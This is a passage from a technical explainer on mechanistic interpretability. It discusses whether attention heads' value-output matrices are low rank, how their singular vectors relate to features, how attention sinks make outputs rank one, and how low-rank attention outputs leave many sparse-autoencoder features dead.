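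Neither experiment shows how many directions an individual head needs, because both truncated a whole layer's W_V, which combines several heads or groups of heads. A better test would take one head at a time, rank the directions of its W_O W_V by their effect on real token vectors, remove the weakest, and compare the loss on training text with the loss on new text. If low-rank values help a model generalise, removing the weakest directions should lower the loss on new text, even if it raises the loss on the training text.

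## What low rank means for interpreting attention heads

Low rank would also make attention heads easier to interpret. If a head's value-output product is nearly rank one, W_O W_V ≈ σ u vᵀ, the head copies essentially only the component of its input along v, and writes it along u. Anyone who knew what both directions represent would know what the head passes on without running the model on any text.

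Most heads in large models have many strong directions, so naming the strongest one explains only part of what they copy. A head's output can also look rank one because of where the head attends, even when its weights have a higher rank.

### Naming a head's directions

*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) applies the singular value decomposition to the value-output products of CLIP, a model that links images with text. Each piece pairs a direction that the head reads with one that it writes. (The paper stacks tokens as rows, so its left singular vectors are the ones the head reads. With tokens as columns, they are the right ones.)

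Researchers can interpret a head of higher rank one piece at a time. *Beyond Components* (2025) finds several independent functions along separate singular directions of a single head, including tracking important entities and handling the start of a sequence. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaces an attention layer with a much larger set of heads, called Lorsa heads, whose value-output products all have rank one by design. Only a few Lorsa heads are active for each token. Groups of them share queries and keys, so each group resembles an ordinary head split into rank-one pieces. The rank-one restriction is meant to make each head read and write only one or a few features, and is not evidence that ordinary heads have rank one.

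The decomposition gives stable directions only when the singular values are well separated. For example, if a 2 × 2 diagonal matrix has singular values 10 and 1, adding 0.01 to both off-diagonal entries turns the singular vectors by less than a tenth of a degree. If the singular values are 1.01 and 1, the same change turns them by 32 degrees. A dominant direction is therefore a property of the head, but when the singular values are nearly equal, the individual directions may be mostly due to chance in training. In the scrambling test on models with up to 7 billion parameters, the top direction of a typical head appeared to hold at most about 7% of the squared size of W_O W_V, so many heads may have this problem.

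### Projecting singular vectors onto the vocabulary

Researchers turn a direction into words by taking its dot product with the vector of every token in the vocabulary and listing the tokens that score highest. Campregher, Chen and colleagues used this method in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) on heads that affect whether a model recalls a fact or copies a false statement from its prompt. A typical prompt states that the official language of Australia is Indonesian, then asks for Australia's official language. They tested GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B on 10,000 such prompts each.

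They first measured how much each head raised the score of the false answer relative to the true one, and compared prompts about locations, languages and organisations. Then they examined the singular vectors of W_O W_V for the heads that mattered most. The table shows their results for six heads of Pythia-6.9B, where L20H18 means head 18 in layer 20.

| Head | Effect on the answer | Words found along its directions |
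|---|---|---|
| L20H18 | Favours the fact for locations and languages | Locations and languages |
| L24H5 | Favours the false answer for locations and the fact for languages | Places in English-speaking Commonwealth countries |
| L21H7 | Favours the fact for organisations | Food, clothing and hobbies |
| L19H31 | Favours the false answer for locations and languages | Some US geography, but also "aluminum", "algae" and "almond" |
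| L16H17 | Favours the false answer for organisations | Hard to interpret, with no geography |
| L15H17 | Favours the false answer in general | Mostly grammatical words |

The words match the head's effect well for L20H18 and poorly for L21H7. For L24H5, they identify the topic but don't show that the head pushes in opposite directions for locations and languages. The stray words for L19H31 all begin with "al", so that direction may reflect spelling as well as meaning. Campregher and colleagues conclude that some heads, most often those that favour the fact, encode information about the topic of the answer. Their conclusion is reasonable, but they compared words and topics informally, and with three broad topics some matches could be coincidences.

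A list of words also can't show whether a head promotes or suppresses them. Reversing the signs of both u and v leaves σ u vᵀ unchanged, so the sign of one singular vector means nothing by itself. The head copies tokens whose scores along u and v have the same sign, and suppresses tokens whose scores have opposite signs. The formula in the paper projects only one of the two vectors, and it doesn't specify whether token vectors are rows or columns, so it's unclear whether that vector is the one the head reads or the one it writes.

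The sign matters for these heads because the ones that favour factual answers seem to work by suppressing whatever answer the prompt contains, true or false. Campregher and colleagues took two such heads in GPT-2, L10H7 and L11H10, and multiplied their attention to the false answer by ten, which raised the number of factual answers from 412 to 5,274 out of 10,000. When the prompt contained the true answer instead, the same change reduced factual answers to less than 70%.

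A rank-one head could not suppress copying in general. Its output is c u, where u is a fixed direction and c is the head's reading of the stated answer. If A and B are the output vectors of two answers, the head favours A over B only when c u·(A − B) is positive. To suppress copying for both answers, it must favour B after reading A, and A after reading B, so the two readings must have opposite signs. With three possible answers, at least two readings have the same sign, and the head would get one of those two cases wrong. Campregher and colleagues cite earlier work in which L10H7 suppressed copying across varied texts, so this head probably needs many directions.

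### A direction is not always a feature

Even with a single dominant direction, the singular vector can differ from the feature that the head detects. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, prove this for query-key products. They assume that each token vector is a sum of feature vectors x₁, x₂, …, which form the columns of a matrix X, and that the head should attend only when x₁ is present in one token and a second feature is present in the other. The trained query-key product then has rank one, but its singular vector on the side of x₁ is proportional to

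(X Xᵀ)⁻¹ x₁

Suppose there are two features, x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (0.6, 0.8). The formula gives the direction (0.8, −0.6), which is 37 degrees away from x₁ and perpendicular to x₂. The head uses this direction because reading along x₁ would also pick up 0.6 of every x₂. The singular vector lines up with x₁ if x₁ is perpendicular to all the other features, or if the features are spread evenly over all directions, which makes X Xᵀ a multiple of the identity.

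The same formula applies to values in a simple case. Suppose a head must write u in proportion to the strength of x₁, and all feature strengths are independent, with mean zero and equal variance. Ordinary least squares then gives W_O W_V = u wᵀ with w = (X Xᵀ)⁻¹ x₁. The write direction u is exactly what the head should add, but the read direction w is shifted away from the other features. The dot product of w with a token vector still gives the head's response to that token, so a word list remains useful. But it would be a mistake to treat w as the model's representation of the feature, for example by removing that direction to delete the feature.

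Franco and colleagues also got an encouraging result from a small model that learned its features and its query-key product together. The model had 100 features in 50 dimensions, and 20 pairs of features mattered to the head. All 40 features in those pairs lined up with singular vectors. Training had made them nearly perpendicular to the rest, so the correction in the formula had little effect. Franco and colleagues found indirect signs of similar alignment in GPT-2 and Pythia, again only for queries and keys.

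One direction can also carry two features, because inputs can point along it or against it. For example, a head could write u when it reads a place name and −u when it reads a date, and both would count as one direction in every measure of rank.

### The rank a head uses

A direction's effect also depends on how much the inputs vary along it, so the rank of the weights can differ from the rank that a head uses. To measure the rank it uses, one can multiply W_O W_V on the right by the square root of the inputs' covariance matrix and compute the singular values of the product. If the principal directions of the inputs match the right singular vectors of W_O W_V, this multiplies each singular value by the inputs' standard deviation along the matching vector.

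Weighting each singular value by how much tokens vary along its input direction can raise or lower the stable rank. A matrix with singular values 10, 1, 1 and 1 has a stable rank of 1.03. If tokens vary by 0.1 along the first direction and by 1 along the others, the weighted values are all 1, and their stable rank is 4. If instead all four singular values are 1 and tokens vary by 10 along the first direction and by 1 along the others, weighting lowers the stable rank from 4 to 1.03.

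The covariance should also be computed using the attention-weighted averages X a from real text. If a head attends only to names, its inputs vary only in the ways names differ, so a covariance computed from all tokens would overestimate the rank the head uses.

### Rank-one pieces that span several heads

A head may also be the wrong unit to interpret, because several heads can share one function. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that doesn't assume each head works alone. It writes every weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, called subcomponents. Unlike singular directions, subcomponents don't have to be perpendicular, and there can be more of them than the matrix has rows or columns. They are trained so that each input needs as few as possible, and so that removing any combination of the others hardly changes the model's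 output. To enforce the second condition, the method searches for the combinations whose removal changes the output most.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 subcomponents stayed in use, and each token needed 205 of them on average. In the second attention layer (layer 1 in their numbering), the query matrix had 15 active subcomponents, the key matrix 48, the value matrix 226 and the output projection 97. Each of these matrices combines six heads, so the value matrix would have rank at most six if each head's value matrix had rank one. The number of subcomponents is only an upper limit on rank, but 226 would be unexpected for a matrix of rank six.

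Many of the subcomponents have clear meanings. One value subcomponent responds to conjunctions such as "and" and "or", and another to words about time and place, such as "December" and "South". But most attention subcomponents have weight in every head, so studying one head at a time would split these functions up. Bushnaq and colleagues also saw signs that some subcomponents take part in two unrelated computations, one when the input points along the read direction and the other when it points against it.

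The decomposition is approximate. With just the subcomponents that the method rated as clearly important, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.95, a level the original model had reached after about 11% of its training. A long enough search also found damaging removals.

In the most detailed example, one head in the layer, L1H1, puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, so researchers would normally call it the previous-token head. But a single pair of query and key subcomponents, each active on more than 96% of tokens, produces this behaviour in several heads. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all of these heads, while removing any other query subcomponent had no visible effect.

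Bushnaq and colleagues then asked whether these heads copy the same information. For each pair of heads, they compared the subspaces that W_O W_V reads from and writes to, giving more weight to directions along which the data vary. The read subspaces were about as similar as those of random matrices or slightly less similar, while the write subspaces were about as similar or slightly more. The researchers suggest that spreading the behaviour over several heads lets the model copy more about the previous token than one head could.

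The paper describes this evidence as weak, although its section heading calls the subspaces non-overlapping. On a scale where identical subspaces score one, two random 128-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space have an overlap of about one sixth, even before weighting by the data. The results therefore show that the heads aren't copies of one another, but not that each carries separate information. They still give a reason not to interpret L1H1 alone, because the other heads also carry information about the previous token.

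### How a sink makes the output rank one

Some researchers look at a head's outputs instead of its weights, where low rank can have a different cause. If every token puts nearly all its attention on one attention sink, each token receives nearly the same vector, so the outputs have rank close to one even if the value matrix has full rank.

Fesser and colleagues prove this in a few lines. Let aᵢ be the attention that token i pays to the sink, let v_s be the sink's value vector, and suppose aᵢ is at least 1 − ε for every token. The output for token i is

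oᵢ = aᵢ v_s + (weighted sum of the other value vectors)

The other weights add up to 1 − aᵢ, which is at most ε. If no value vector is longer than M, the second term is therefore no longer than εM. Stacking the outputs as the rows of a matrix O gives

O = a v_sᵀ + E

where a is the column of weights aᵢ and each row of E has length at most εM. The first term has rank one, and nothing in the argument restricts W_V.

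How close O is to rank one depends on the length of the sink's value vector. Let q be M divided by the length of v_s. The part of O outside its top direction can't exceed E in total size, and the top singular value is at least the size of the first term minus the size of E. It follows that

stable rank of O ≤ 1 + (εq / (1 − ε − εq))²

as long as the denominator is positive.

| Length of the sink's value vector, relative to M | Stable rank at most, if ε = 5% | Stable rank at most, if ε = 1% |
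|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.003 | 1.0001 |
| One fifth | 1.13 | 1.003 |
| One tenth | 2.2 | 1.01 |
| One twentieth | No limit | 1.06 |

The lower rows apply to many language models. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) examined five of them and found that the sink's value vector was typically 5% to 30% as long as an ordinary one in the same head. When the sink's vector is that short, the other tokens can contribute as much to the output as the sink does, even though they receive little attention. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats only sinks with large value vectors as likely to have much influence on the model's computation.

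A toy task from Fesser and colleagues shows that rank-one outputs don't require rank-one values. Each sequence contains 32 random vectors with 64 entries each, and the model must add a rotated copy of one of them to every position. The sequence's content determines which one. The trained two-layer model did this with a sink, and the layer's outputs within each sequence had a stable rank of about one. But the copied vector differs between sequences and can point in any direction in 64-dimensional space, and a rank-one value-output product could pass on only one number from it.

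To check that the sink's value carried the content, they replaced it with the corresponding value from another sequence. In the second layer, this changed every position in almost exactly the same way, and the change had a cosine similarity of 0.94 with the difference between the two rotated vectors. Inserting an ordinary value from the other sequence caused a change of similar size but did not bring the output closer to that sequence's target.

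In large image models, rank-one outputs seem to carry less information. Fesser and colleagues repeated the replacement experiment on sinks whose value vectors have normal size. Setting the sink value to zero changed the model's later representations substantially, but using the sink value from a different image changed them much less. These heads added nearly the same vector to every token of every image, so the vector is closer to a learned constant than to a feature of the image, and it would be a mistake to interpret its direction as the one thing the head reads.

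Subtracting the average output over many texts or images removes such a constant.

### Attention outputs use fewer dimensions

*Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* measures rank after this subtraction, for the combined output of all the heads in a layer. For each model, it collects 10 million output vectors and divides their effective rank by the number of dimensions. This ratio is about 60% for attention outputs and about 90% for feedforward outputs and the residual stream (the token vectors that every layer adds to).

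The gap between attention and feedforward outputs appears in every model the paper lists, but the comparison with the residual stream is less consistent. The table shows effective ranks in the middle layer of four models.

| Model and text | Attention output | Feedforward output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, mixed text | 515 | 703 | 656 |
| Pythia-2.8B, mixed text | 1,670 | 2,252 | 2,327 |
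| Qwen3-4B, mixed text | 1,122 | 1,485 | 990 |
| Qwen3-8B, computer code | 2,410 | 3,495 | 2,000 |

In both Qwen rows, the residual stream has a lower effective rank than the attention output.

The output projection accounts for part of the reduction. Let z be the outputs of all the heads before W_O, joined into one vector. The variance of the layer's output along a unit vector e is then

(variance of z along the direction of W_Oᵀ e) × ‖W_Oᵀ e‖²

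The second factor depends only on the weights, and the paper finds that it shrinks some directions further. One likely reason is that heads write to overlapping subspaces. In a standard layer, the head dimensions add up to the model's width, so any overlap leaves some directions unused.

An effective rank of 60% is low compared with other activations but very far from rank one. In Llama-3.1-8B, the middle layer's output has an effective rank of about 2,523 out of 4,096. The layer has 32 heads, so exactly rank-one value-output products would limit the output to 32 dimensions. Effective rank is sensitive to weak directions, but the paper's second measurement, which kept only the strongest directions, also gave far more than 32. Recovering 99% of the performance lost by removing the attention output entirely took 39% of its dimensions, which is about 1,600, or 50 per head.

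### Dead features in sparse autoencoders

The lower rank of attention outputs causes problems for sparse autoencoders, a popular tool in interpretability research. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one recognisable concept. A feature is dead if it never activates, which the paper tests over 10 million tokens. Dead features waste computation and leave fewer directions for explaining the model.

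Autoencoders trained on attention outputs have far more of them. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B with a dictionary of 32,768 features, 64 of which are active for each token.

| Layer | Effective rank, attention output | Dead features | Effective rank, residual stream | Dead features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2,351 | 75.7% | 3,664 | 0.06% |
| 15 | 2,506 | 54.7% | 3,611 | 8.0% |
| 23 | 2,654 | 56.7% | 3,634 | 0.09% |

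The proposed explanation for dead features is that features start out in random directions, while the activations vary mainly within a smaller subspace. A feature that starts mostly outside that subspace responds weakly and may never become one of the 64 strongest. Rank can't be the only factor, since layers 15 and 23 of the residual stream have almost the same effective rank but very different numbers of dead features.

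The paper's remedy, Active Subspace Initialization, computes the strongest directions of the activations and projects every feature onto them before training. The researchers used 768 of the 4,096 directions. In layer 15, with 50 active features per token, this cut the number of dead features from about 16,100 to 4, and the autoencoder reconstructed the activations more accurately. Starting from a random subspace of reduced dimension made the results worse, so the benefit comes from choosing the right directions and not just from using fewer.

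With a dictionary of a million features, the new starting directions alone still left many features dead. The researchers also switched to SparseAdam, which updates only active features, because the usual optimiser can keep applying outdated momentum to features that stay inactive. Together, the two changes cut the share of dead features from 87% to below 1%.

The paper's conclusion calls low rank a key cause of dead features, but its discussion of limitations describes only a strong correlation with an unresolved mechanism. The experiment with random subspaces is evidence that the mismatch between the starting features and the data helps cause dead features. So is the remedy's small effect on the residual stream, where there was less mismatch to correct.

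Reviving features did not make their meanings more consistent. In a blind rating of consistency, features from the ordinary and improved autoencoders both averaged about 3.5 out of 5.
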